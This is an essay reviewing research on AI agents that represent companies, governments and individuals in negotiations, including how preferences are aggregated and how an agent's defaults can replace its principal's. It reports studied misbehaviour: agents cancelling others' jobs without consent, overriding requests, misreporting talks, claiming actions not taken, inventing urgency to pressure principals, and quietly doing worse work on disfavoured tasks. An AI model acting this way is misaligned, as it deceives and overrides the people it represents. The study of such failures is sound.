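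Asking the model afterwards how it reached its answer may not reveal the rule it used. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, had four small models make recommendations for imaginary groups of four people. Three of the models made recommendations closest to those produced by adding up everyone's ratings. Their explanations often mentioned averages, which would give the same result, but they also mentioned diversity or similarity between users, or called an option popular without defining popularity. Larger models may give better explanations, but a group that cares which rule is used to combine its members' preferences should state it in the mandate.

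Du's instructions worked well, so a single sentence in the mandate could prevent most unrequested choices, but it has to come from someone entitled to write it. In Du's tests, one user gave permission on behalf of both people. If the head of sales did that for the whole company, the legal department would have good reason to object. A company's rules about who must approve a contract may settle who can write the sentence.

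It also helps to choose the rule early, before the departments know which package each rule leads to. A model can make the choice transparent by listing those outcomes, but each department can then see which rule favours it. The departments would probably repeat their argument about the packages as an argument about the rules.

### Inconsistent, incomplete or undisclosed

A group that can't give its representative a clear answer may have one of three problems, each of which needs different treatment. Its preferences are inconsistent if it answers every comparison but the answers form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They are incomplete if it has no answer to some comparison, even after thinking about it. They are undisclosed if the members have answers they haven't told the representative.

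| Problem | What to ask | What the answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent | "A or B? B or C? C or A?" | Clear majorities that form a circle |
| Incomplete | "Would a small discount on A settle it?" | The group still can't choose between A and C |
| Undisclosed | "What would you say if only I could see it?" | An answer that didn't come up in the meeting |

To find an inconsistency, the agent has to ask about every pair, because it will miss the cycle if it infers the last answer from the others. It should also get each member's full ranking, because if every member is consistent and the group isn't, more questions about what people want will not remove the cycle. But individuals can have cyclic preferences too. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a 1954 study in which 62 students compared three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen of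 the students had cyclic preferences, apparently because they picked whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities. An agent should be careful about announcing a cycle it has only predicted. If it is wrong about a quarter of individual choices, as in the lottery experiment, it could easily predict a cycle that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

The discount question separates incomplete preferences from indifference. If the lawyers think A and C are equally good, a $100 discount on A should make them prefer A. If they still can't decide, they probably have no settled way to compare a faster release with a greater risk of being sued. More facts about that risk might help them. If pressed for an answer, they would give one, but they may have made it up on the spot, so the representative shouldn't treat it as a firm preference.

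A better interview can directly fix only one of the three problems, undisclosed preferences. The agent can speak to each member alone, explain who will see the answers, and ask what the member fears would happen if the others knew. Legal may have kept quiet about C because the chief executive likes A. If so, the agent needs legal's permission before including its ranking in any total, because with only three votes the others could work out who voted for what.

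## How companies and nations form a negotiating position

Even if the legal department lets the agent report its ranking, the company has no negotiating position until somebody with authority adopts one, and that person may not work in any of the three departments. A representative therefore has to identify its principal before it can learn what the principal wants.

### Chains of principals

In a company, shareholders elect a board, the board appoints managers, and the managers tell a team what to negotiate. The problem that Jensen and Meckling described between owners and managers can arise at every step. Suppose a supplier charges $360,000 a year for software, or $900,000 for three years paid in advance. Paying in advance would save the shareholders $180,000, but the manager earns a bonus for keeping this year's spending low, so he prefers to pay annually. The purchasing team has a target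 for discounts, so it might pay for three years even if the company will need the software for only one. An AI that interviewed only the manager could report his wishes accurately and still negotiate the wrong deal for the company.

A country's trade ministry may write the mandate, but other ministries, the legislature and the public can each stop the deal. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the example of farm trade talks between the United States and the European Community. Any change to the Community's farm policy needed the consent of every member government, and each government had to win support at home, sometimes from several coalition parties. Robert Strauss, who led American trade negotiations in the 1970s, said he spent as much time negotiating with American industry, unions and Congress as with other countries.

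Agency problems can also affect the terms of a deal. In *Delegated Bargaining*, Kosterina (2021) models a president who can either negotiate in person or send a diplomat, and applies the same model to a company director and a division manager. Diplomats settle for worse terms than the president would, but only they know what an agreement would cost to carry out, so they turn down deals that would cost too much. When talks drag on, the other side does better the more closely the diplomat's interests match the president's, so closer alignment doesn't guarantee better terms. This may not apply to AI representatives, because Kosterina's diplomats want credit for the deal and gain nothing if the president makes it.

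An AI that takes instructions from several people also needs a way to decide whose to follow when they conflict. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* describes a test in which an agent receives an order from a chief executive and a conflicting request from an engineer. Leading models were much worse at following instructions when users disagreed. The test gives the chief executive more authority, but a real company may give an engineer the final say on security, so an agent should ask for the company's approval rules instead of guessing from job titles.

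### Two negotiations at once

Putnam describes diplomacy as a "two-level game". A negotiator bargains with the other country and with people at home, and both have to accept the deal. Putnam calls the set of deals that people at home would ratify a "win-set".

Suppose country B wants country A to cut its tariff on cheese, and they are negotiating what percentage of the tariff A will remove. A's legislature would ratify any cut up to 60%, and B's would ratify any cut of at least 50%. Deals are therefore possible between 50% and 60%, and if the negotiators split the difference, they will settle on 55%. The table shows what happens if A's legislature is stricter.

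| Largest cut A's legislature would accept | Deals both countries could ratify | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 to 60 | 55 |
| 52 | 50 to 52 | 51 |
| 45 | None | No deal |

If the limit is 52, A's negotiator gains by saying so, because B then can't expect more than 52. During the Panama Canal talks, for example, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A dictator's diplomats can't make this excuse as convincingly. A's negotiator also has a reason to claim a limit of 52 when the real one is 60. But if both sides exaggerate, they may conclude that no deal is possible when one is.

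If the limit is 45, no deal is possible, however well the negotiators bargain over the tariff. They may not know this. If they sign at 55 and A's legislature refuses, A has broken its promise without meaning to, which Putnam calls "involuntary defection".

### Learning the limits and keeping them secret

An AI could privately ask legislators what they would vote for. It might find that the limit is 45 only because twelve members from dairy districts would oppose anything higher, and that a fund for small farms would raise it to 55. The fund would make a deal possible between 50 and 55. Putnam points out that such payments should go to people whose votes they might change, regardless of how much they benefit the country as a whole. A concession that pleases a committed free-trader gains no votes. The Carter administration offered wavering senators public works projects to get the Panama Canal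 treaty ratified.

The same information would be valuable to the other side. If B learned that A's legislature would accept 60, it could hold out for 60 instead of settling for 55. Governments have had some protection because outsiders misjudged their domestic politics. According to Putnam, negotiators at the Bonn economic summit of 1978 were usually wrong about domestic politics in the other countries. An AI that interviews everyone in a government would gather knowledge that had been scattered among many people, so one stolen file could reveal every faction's limit.

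Total secrecy has drawbacks too, because a country can benefit from a tight limit only if it convinces the other side that the limit is real. Before the Bonn summit, President Carter sent a senator to persuade the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that the United States could not free its oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. Ideally, A would convince B that A's legislature will certainly pass 52 and certainly reject 53. Negotiators looking for new packages also need fairly accurate information about what each side's people want. A representative should therefore choose what to disclose, and ask permission before disclosing any faction's answer.

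### Positions left vague on purpose

Groups often avoid saying exactly what they want because a vague position keeps more deals possible. In an example adapted from Putnam, an employer might offer a union with 100 members higher pay or better pensions, and the union will strike if it rejects the offer.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Pay | Strike | Pensions |
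| 45 | Pensions | Strike | Pay |
| 10 | Pensions | Pay | Strike |

The members would ratify either higher pay or better pensions by 55 votes to 45 if the alternative were a strike. But if an AI asked them to choose between the two, pensions would win by the same margin, and the AI might write a mandate that demands pensions. If the employer can afford only higher pay, the negotiator will then have to refuse an offer that the members would have ratified. A union in which 90 members put pay first, a strike second and pensions last would be harder to make a deal with, because it would ratify only higher pay.

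As long as the union's leaders ask only for "a better package", both camps can support them. If the leaders named pensions, 45 members would know that they had lost before the talks began. A group that has fought over a precise position may also be unwilling to reopen the fight when the other side offers something different. Henry Kissinger thought governments were increasingly reluctant "to hazard a hard-won domestic consensus" in international talks.

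An interviewer can also do damage by asking each faction for its demands and combining them. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about shipping lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. The group that cares most about an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. Putnam warns that if each group sets the position on its own issue, the other side will almost certainly be unable to ratify the package. Interviews might harden these positions, since the students who talked to Bergen and Kraus's AI afterward rated the disputed issues as more important. Consulting more people can also bring in groups that would lose little if the talks failed, leaving fewer deals that could pass.

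The Bonn summit shows that an official position can leave out what powerful people inside a government want. Germany agreed to extra government stimulus worth 1% of its national product, the United States promised to free oil prices, and Japan promised to aim for 7% growth. Each government had publicly resisted the demand made of it, but a powerful minority inside each one already wanted to meet it. Chancellor Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and, in Putnam's account, "let himself be pushed". An AI that tallied the views of ministries and coalition parties might have reported that Germany opposed the stimulus. If it had recorded Schmidt's real view and the record had leaked, his opponents at home could have organised against him, and the Americans would have had less reason to offer anything in return.

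### Disagreement that surfaces too late

If a vague position leaves a disagreement undiscussed, the disagreement may reappear when the group has to ratify the deal. In trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to abolish it. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements over the islands, but politicians in one country or the other rejected them.

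After the American Selling Price failure, Congress passed a 1974 law that guaranteed a straight yes-or-no vote on the next trade agreement and set up committees of business and other private groups to advise the negotiators. Through the committees, these groups had to face the consequences of their demands while they could still adjust them. But early consultation doesn't always work. In 1977, the International Monetary Fund rewrote its loan terms for Italy after talking to unions and left-wing parties. The Communists supported the new terms at first, but their support collapsed when the party's factions quarreled.

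Openness may also make the losing side more willing to accept a decision. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had an AI interview people about their experiences with policy issues, then showed participants these experiences alongside predictions of who would support each policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, those who used the display considered the process more legitimate and trusted it more, although every participant saw decisions that went against their preferences. The participants had no jobs or budgets at stake, so a department about to lose staff might react differently.

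A representative can avoid most of the conflict between vagueness and openness by asking a narrower question. Members ratifying a deal choose between that deal and no deal, so the AI could ask each union member privately about each offer, "Would you vote for this if the alternative were a strike?" It could learn that both the pay offer and the pension offer would pass without making either camp declare a demand. The union has to know whether members would ratify an offer before its negotiator signs anything, but members can put off the argument over pay and pensions until the employer shows which it can afford, and they can avoid it entirely if the employer can afford only one.

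### One agent for everyone or one each

A company could have a single AI collect every department's views, or give each department its own AI and let the AIs work out a position. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where people's requests competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise. The study tested up to five models in each of four environments: two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.

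- **Computing budget:** between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- **Merge queue:** four programmers want their fixes added to a product before a deadline, but there isn't time to test them all.
- **Clinic:** urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. Someone has to move a routine appointment for each of them and rebook the patient who loses it.
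- **Personal assistant:** between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a trip. One of them makes a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish.

In each environment, either a single agent served everyone or each person had their own agent, and the separate agents could exchange messages. The table shows the results for the two Claude models. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third gives the share of cases in which the clinic fitted in the urgent patient on time and rebooked the other patient.

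| Environment | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, with each patient's details spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the personal assistant environment, the single agent honoured the special request about twice as often as the separate agents. When Paliskara and colleagues stopped the separate agents from messaging each other, those agents did far worse with the computing budget (7% for Opus 5 and 2% for Sonnet 5) and rarely honoured the special request. But in the clinic, agents that couldn't message each other did as well or better with every model except GPT-5.6 Terra, possibly because they could still read shared patient notes.

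The agents failed in different ways. In the computing environment, many did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a group can do well even when one of its members is treated badly.

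Agents also overrode other users' requests in the personal assistant environment, for example by removing a dish that someone had asked for. This happened at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that its information did not support. Paliskara and colleagues did not establish that either behaviour caused the poor results. They have better evidence that agents acted too early. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its working context in only 47% to 67% of runs. When it hadn't, the agent honoured the request much less often.

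The fixes that worked differed between environments:

- With the computing budget, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value took the Claude teams past the single agent in groups of four and eight, though not in groups of sixteen.
- In the merge queue, separate agents reached 97% when they knew the release manager's priorities and a lead told them which fix to drop. Opus 5 did about as well without the lead.
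- In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95% and Sonnet 5's from 65% to 92%, across all scenarios. Both beat the single agent, but it did not receive those instructions.
- In the personal assistant environment, software that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs and 62% of Sonnet 5's. Simply running them again rescued 46% and 30%. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

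A company could use similar fixes when it forms a position, by giving every department's agent the same written priorities and preventing any agent from sending an offer until it has read the other departments' messages. The experiment suggests that, without these fixes, a single agent would be better for collecting views.

But the users in these scenarios had no reason to deceive the single agent, whereas a department competing for money might exaggerate its needs. The scenarios also involved no negotiation with an outside party. The researchers used Claude models to judge consent and unsupported claims, without checking the results against human judgments.

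Other research suggests that the number of agents is only part of the explanation. Anthropic found that teams of agents with a common goal were more effective than a single agent, though less ethical. Yet on CooperBench, a set of 652 programming tasks, pairs of older models succeeded only 25% of the time, about half the rate of one agent doing both parts. A common goal may help, but agents that share one can still coordinate badly.

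### Whether people trust these representatives

People may prefer to have their own agent even if a shared one would get better results. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for 746 Americans to help divide budgets for AI policy: joining a discussion with AI agents, briefing an AI representative that joined one for them, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for having a representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Participants rated the first two about equally fair. They split evenly when asked to compare a representative with a discussion among humans, and 80% were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate the process.

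Their worry seems justified. In simulated discussions, agents had more influence over the final budget if their users told them to write longer messages or be less cooperative. In 6,000 discussions between Gemini models, having a representative in the group brought the budget about 6.2 percentage points closer to what a person wanted. Agents that stated preferences as numbers brought it about 2.5 points closer than those that didn't. Departments that used such agents would therefore have a reason to make precise demands, even if the company would be better off with a vague position.

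There is much less evidence about trust in AI representatives for whole groups. Anthis and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted such agents to represent communities and organisations, but their discussion doesn't cover the answers, and each agent in the experiment represented only one person. Someone who trusts an agent they briefed themselves may feel differently about one their employer briefed.

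### What companies and governments do now

Companies use AI to negotiate, mostly with suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that Boeing and BP use other firms' software to manage purchasing negotiations. These systems typically work within fixed approval rules, and a person may have to sign off on the deal.

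When a language model negotiates for a company or nation, its prompt serves as the mandate, so whoever writes the prompt can have a large effect on the terms. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. Their settings explained part of the variation in how the two sides split the gains, and 90% of that part came from how patient the prompts told the agents to be. A purchasing analyst who sets an agent's patience may be making a decision that the finance director would want to make.

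These companies already know roughly what they want from a supplier. There is little public evidence of AI being used for the earlier step of turning several departments' views into a position. *LLM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering*, by Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, describes a benchmark called PeopleJoin, in which an agent finds the right colleagues in an invented organisation of 2 to 20 people, questions them and combines their answers. But the agent collects facts and documents, which colleagues have less reason to distort than their demands. In 2025, Washington, D.C. used the platform Deliberation.io to support public discussion. That is closer to gathering views, but it was not for a negotiation.

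There is even less evidence from diplomacy. No foreign ministry appears to have published an account of using AI to interview other ministries and draft a mandate. Some may be using AI this way in secret, because if they announced it, other governments would learn that a record of the country's internal limits exists.

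## How an agent's own preferences can replace the principal's

A mandate can be accurate and still leave much of a negotiation undecided. If a trade ministry's instructions cover tariffs but not how to settle disputes, its agent still needs a position on disputes, and one likely source is the model's own preferences. Using them would be preference substitution, which can happen in at least five ways.

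| Route | Example from the freelancer's negotiation | Where researchers have seen something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults fill a gap | The freelancer never mentioned risk, and the agent swaps a share of the sales for a small fixed fee | Investment choices, and policy opinions on a public website |
| Trained habits shape concessions | The agent has orders to hold out for $5,000, but drops to $4,700 when the client repeats a demand | Bargaining games |
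| The provider has a stake | The marketplace that runs the agent earns commission on signed contracts, so the agent recommends the first offer | Product recommendations |
| The interview steers the principal | The agent keeps praising flexibility, and the freelancer ends up saying that the deadline hardly matters | Conversations about policies and personal dilemmas |
| The agent has an aim of its own | The agent gives way on the last ten clauses to avoid the tedious work of checking them | Choices between tasks, but no negotiations |

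The remedies differ. Better instructions could fix the first problem, for example, but would do nothing about the commission.

### What a model does when nobody mentions risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments without telling them how much risk the investor would tolerate. Each investment had an average return, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the returns vary. They then found the value of β that best explained each model's choices under this formula:

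V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

A higher β means that the model gives up more return to avoid risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, but the highest β was nearly four times the lowest. For example, suppose a safe investment returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The model with the lowest β (0.0031, a small Qwen model) would favor the risky investment, valuing it at 8.8 and the safe one at 5.6. The model with the highest β (0.0114, a small Mistral model) would favor the safe investment, valuing it at 4.4 and the risky one at 0.1. Two freelancers who said nothing about risk could therefore get opposite contracts because they use different models.

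The models mostly ranked investments consistently and respected clear differences in quality. But adding a plainly worse third option often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. This could change the decision when the model was close to indifferent, so a client might change an agent's choice by adding a bad offer to the list. The models had to answer with a single letter, and an agent that reasons first may behave differently.

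Buchanan and Foster also trained a small Llama model towards two chosen attitudes to risk, one of them almost neutral, and its choices closely matched both targets. A principal could use this method to replace a model's default preference with their own, but a provider could also use it to train in a preference the principal doesn't share.

### Habermolt

Defaults can also fill in a user's opinions. *Habermolt*, by Joseph Low and colleagues, describes a public website where AI agents debate policy questions while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user and records what it considers worth keeping in a free-text memory, which it takes into every debate. The user sets how often the agent looks for new debates. The agent joins a debate if it judges its memory sufficient, and writes a short opinion on the user's behalf. Users can also send their agent to a particular debate, in which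 case it first interviews them about the topic.

The agents next look for a statement they can all accept. Any agent can propose one, and each agent ranks all the proposals. The site uses these rankings to compare the statements in pairs and choose a winner. If an agent proposes a statement later, the site puts it in the middle of the other agents' rankings until they reconsider. Users can edit the memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. A weekly email shows them one recent action, the one a model considers most likely to misrepresent them.

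By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on the site's own system | 0.745 | 766 |
| On outside software connected to the site | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

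In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents met the researchers' threshold for a substantial memory, which was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly closer to everyone else's (a correlation of 0.15).

Most likely, the agents' memories contained little about the topic, so the model gave its usual answer. The outside agents probably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as similar, which suggests that many models have the same usual answers.

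Low and colleagues caution that similarity is an imperfect proxy for faithful representation. Users may in fact agree with each other, and a distinctive opinion can still misrepresent its user. The comparison also wasn't randomised. People who did a topic interview had chosen the debate themselves and may have had stronger views, and only 33 opinions were based on such interviews. Still, it is hard to believe that 36 people would independently choose the same four opening words.

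Users rarely corrected their agents. Of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site's own system and had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but I suspect most never looked. When users did make a change, the site couldn't distinguish an agent's mistake from a user's change of mind. Correcting an agent's memory affected future debates but not existing opinions, so users with the busiest agents would have the most to fix by hand.

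The researchers also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the site's debates. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, rated how specific each statement was from 1 to 5. For each agent, they also assessed whether the statement fitted that agent's profile and opinion better than a plain summary written by one model.

| Method | Preferred to the plain summary (OpenAI judge, Anthropic judge) | How actionable, out of 5 (same judges) |
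|---|---|---|
| Agents propose and rank statements, as on the site | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model writes a statement, with orders to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

No method did best on both specificity and support. A general statement can keep all its supporters because it decides so little, but adding who must do what, and by when, will lose some of them. This trade-off was much smaller in the Anthropic judge's scores than in the OpenAI judge's. Contracts consist mostly of specifics, so wide agreement among agents on general principles wouldn't help a negotiator much. If an opinion came from the model's defaults, a statement that fits it may not represent the user at all.

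### The used-car experiment

The agents in *Agentic Interactions* did not converge in this way. Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write separate instructions for two agents, one buying a 2020 Toyota Camry and one selling it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in that range split $4,000 between them. Participants could test their instructions in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. Their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their two agents won on average. Other participants bargained over the same car themselves.

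eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* is the fullest public account of the sample, but it is a summary by a company that sells simulated buyers and so has an interest in the result. It reports that 299 people wrote instructions and 304 negotiated in person. The variance in outcomes was 16.5% higher with agents. About 35% of the deals between people split the $4,000 evenly, compared with roughly 14% of the deals between agents.

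Who wrote the instructions explained most of the variation, 73% according to notes on a talk Imas gave in January 2026. Measured traits such as demographics and negotiating experience explained about 17%, and differences in the prompts' text explained 63%. These figures overlap, so they don't add up to 73%. Changing the model made little difference. The agents had no information about the gender of the people they represented, but it still predicted results. According to eLLMo's summary, women did worse than men when they sold the car in person, but their selling agents did better than men's.

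### How both results can hold

Habermolt's agents often had to give opinions on questions their users had never discussed with them. The car buyers and sellers wrote instructions for one negotiation, after practising it. An agent's defaults have the most influence where its instructions cover the least, which would also explain why the Habermolt agents' opinions became more varied after a topic interview.

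The two studies also measured different things. Similar wording and varied outcomes could easily occur in the same negotiation, since two agents can write nearly identical messages and settle at prices $1,000 apart. Opinions that open with the same phrase may also recommend different policies.

The wide spread of outcomes among the car agents, though, doesn't prove that they represented people well, just as a narrow spread doesn't prove that agents represented people badly. Everyone in that experiment had the same goal, to win as much of the $4,000 as possible. If the agents had served that goal equally well, it wouldn't have mattered who wrote the instructions. The differences came from how people wrote, including habits and assumptions they may not have noticed. Someone who writes gentle instructions out of politeness may lose $1,000 that they wanted to keep, because the agent follows their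 personality at the expense of their preferences.

### Conceding out of habit

A model can have clear instructions and still bargain in a way that its principal wouldn't. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian and colleagues had 216 people play a chip-trading game, then gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same starting positions. Every player knew exactly what each chip was worth to them, so the models didn't have to guess what to value. The models tended to make cautious offers that gave a lot to the other side, and other copies of the model usually accepted. People made offers that looked fairer but were refused more often.

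In the version with three colours of chip, groups of models captured about 62% of the possible gains and groups of people about 59%, so the models' generosity didn't reduce the total. But each model played against copies of itself, which were equally generous in return. It would probably have gained less against a tougher opponent.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones can bargain well. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students in scenarios from an MBA negotiation course. A skilled agent may still give in under pressure. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists "capitulation" among the ways an agent can fail its principal. An agent capitulates when it abandons the principal's stated position because of an ultimatum, a false deadline or simple repetition. The paper treats this as separate from leaking secrets, since an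 agent can keep the freelancer's minimum confidential and still give in on the price.

Habits can also make an agent too tough. When Pan and colleagues gave agents a principal to consult, the agents' opening offers became more aggressive on average, even though the preferences were the same, though in one game about dividing books, hats and balls the offers became less aggressive. To tell whether a concession is a bad habit or good tactics, researchers need to know what a competent negotiator would have done. Liang and Xu use the equilibrium that game theory predicts for their supply contracts as this benchmark. It lets them distinguish an agent that gives value to the other side from one that destroys value by delaying or by accepting a deal worse than walking away.

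### When the provider has a stake

Suppose a marketplace runs the freelancer's agent and takes 10% of the fee. The client has offered $4,500 and might pay $5,000 after another week of talks. Holding out could earn the freelancer another $450 but the marketplace only $50, and the client might leave, so the marketplace would rather have the contract signed today. It also decides how the agent works. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* points out that users can't see whether their agent has an incentive to promote sponsored products.

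The evidence so far comes from shopping rather than bargaining. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. In every model, a user's request of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the effect of sponsorship, with the important exception of harmful sponsored products. This result is encouraging for someone comparing flights, but less useful to a principal who never sees the alternatives because they came up in talks that only the agent attended.

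Providers differ in how they make money. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may show ads below its answers to some users on its free and cheaper plans, and that Google can place ads within its AI summaries, while Anthropic says that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes a form of advertising that is harder to notice than an ad below an answer, in which advertisers bid for changes inside the model that make their brand more prominent in what it writes. The design weighs the platform's revenue against the user's benefit in a single formula that penalizes very intrusive changes, but the user's benefit is only one term in that formula, and the user doesn't write it. I know of no public evidence that a provider has tilted an agent's negotiations in this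 way, but the method isn't inherently limited to promoting brand names.

### Interviews that change the answer

An agent can also change the principal's preferences before the talks begin. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people who talked aloud with a model about a contested issue shifted their opinions compared with a control group, even when the model had no instructions to persuade them. The control group's opinions barely moved (the correlation between before and after was 0.94), so ordinary indecision can't explain the shift.

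A model told to be neutral may still change a person's priorities. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) had people discuss dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to argue for any value, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. Other participants only read a fixed response written by AI. Talking to the models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. Even a temporary shift could matter a great deal if someone's agent records their priorities that afternoon and starts bargaining in the evening. A freelancer in that frame of mind might give the hospice project less weight than they would the following week.

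People are unlikely to notice when an agent's preferences replace their own. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) rated their AI interviewer above the midpoint of the scale for impartiality, but an interviewer can seem impartial and still influence the answers. The operator has influence too, because *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) cites evidence that different system prompts (the operator's standing instructions) can greatly change how an AI interviewer behaves and what it asks. The paper also cites evidence that models tend not to probe far enough to learn a person's particular motives. An interviewer that stops at the first general answer leaves the agent more gaps to fill with its own defaults.

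The freelancer's preferences may have changed because they learned something, which would not be a loss. Deliberative polls also exist to change people's minds, so *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the shifts that models cause with the shifts seen in deliberative polls on the same proposals. This seems a better standard than no change at all, but it works only for public questions on which somebody has run a poll, and so not for what a freelancer should want from a client.

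The influence can continue during the talks. Besides misreporting the talks to their principals, some agents that Pan and colleagues tested claimed to have done things they hadn't, or pressured their principals with invented urgency. At least one of these problems occurred in 14.3% of the games with a principal present. One agent announced that it would finalise the deal unless its principal objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. This behaviour was unrelated to how much the principal earned, so it doesn't look like a tactic on anyone's behalf. The principals were also language models, and a real person might have objected or rushed a decision.

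### Aims of the agent's own

There is now good evidence that models have consistent preferences, in the limited sense that they reliably choose some things over others. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and made them carry out the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

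Some of these preferences would matter in a representative. An agent that avoids unwelcome truths is badly suited to telling a founder that the high-price deal would let the investor fire them. One that dislikes tedium might skim the schedules at the back of a contract. Among work tasks, the models tended to favour professional and technical services and rank property last, which could be a slight problem for anyone who wants help buying a house.

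But choosing an outcome is different from working towards it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The resulting rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions and said a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. If the models wanted the outcomes they had ranked highly, they should have written better when one of those was at stake.

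The models did not do better work for a highly ranked outcome. AI judges who couldn't see the reward preferred that work 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better. When the prompt simply urged them to make an effort, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time.

When the prize would fund something harmful, of a kind that developers probably train models to avoid, the judges preferred the models' work to work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. The models sometimes refused these tasks, but Zhou and Ackerman left the refusals out of the comparison, so the result reflects worse work from models that had complied. An AI representative might also do a worse job for an arms manufacturer or a tobacco company without warning the company, although nobody has tested this in a negotiation.

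The fifth route remains the most speculative. Models have preferences that could interfere with a principal's, but Zhou and Ackerman's result is a reason to doubt that a model will pursue whatever it ranks highly. However, they tested writing quality, and models' preferences do show up in choices like the one an agent makes between two acceptable deals.

### Changing the model, then the person

Researchers could find out how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model by varying the model and the principal's profile one at a time. Suppose two freelancers, Ana and Ben, have minimum fees of $5,000 and $4,000. Their profiles describe their circumstances but don't give these figures. Each of two models sees a series of finished offers and decides which to accept, first for Ana, then for Ben, then for a freelancer with no profile. The table shows the lowest fee accepted, averaged over many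 repeats.

| Profile | Model A | Model B | The person's real minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $4,700 | $4,300 | $5,000 |
| None | $4,650 | $4,250 | |
| Ben | $4,600 | $4,200 | $4,000 |

Changing the model moves the minimum by $400, while changing the person moves it by only $100. The two people's actual minimums differ by $1,000, so the agents reflect a tenth of that difference. Model A would serve Ana better and model B would serve Ben better, but only because each model's default happens to be closer to what that person wants.

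The row without a profile is essential because it can reveal a default that both models share. If both had a default of $4,450, changing the model would make no difference, and a researcher might conclude that the principal's preferences had determined the result. Wang and colleagues found that models rank types of question in much the same order (the typical correlation between two models was 0.79), so they may well share defaults. Shared defaults may also partly explain why changing the model mattered so little in the used-car experiment.

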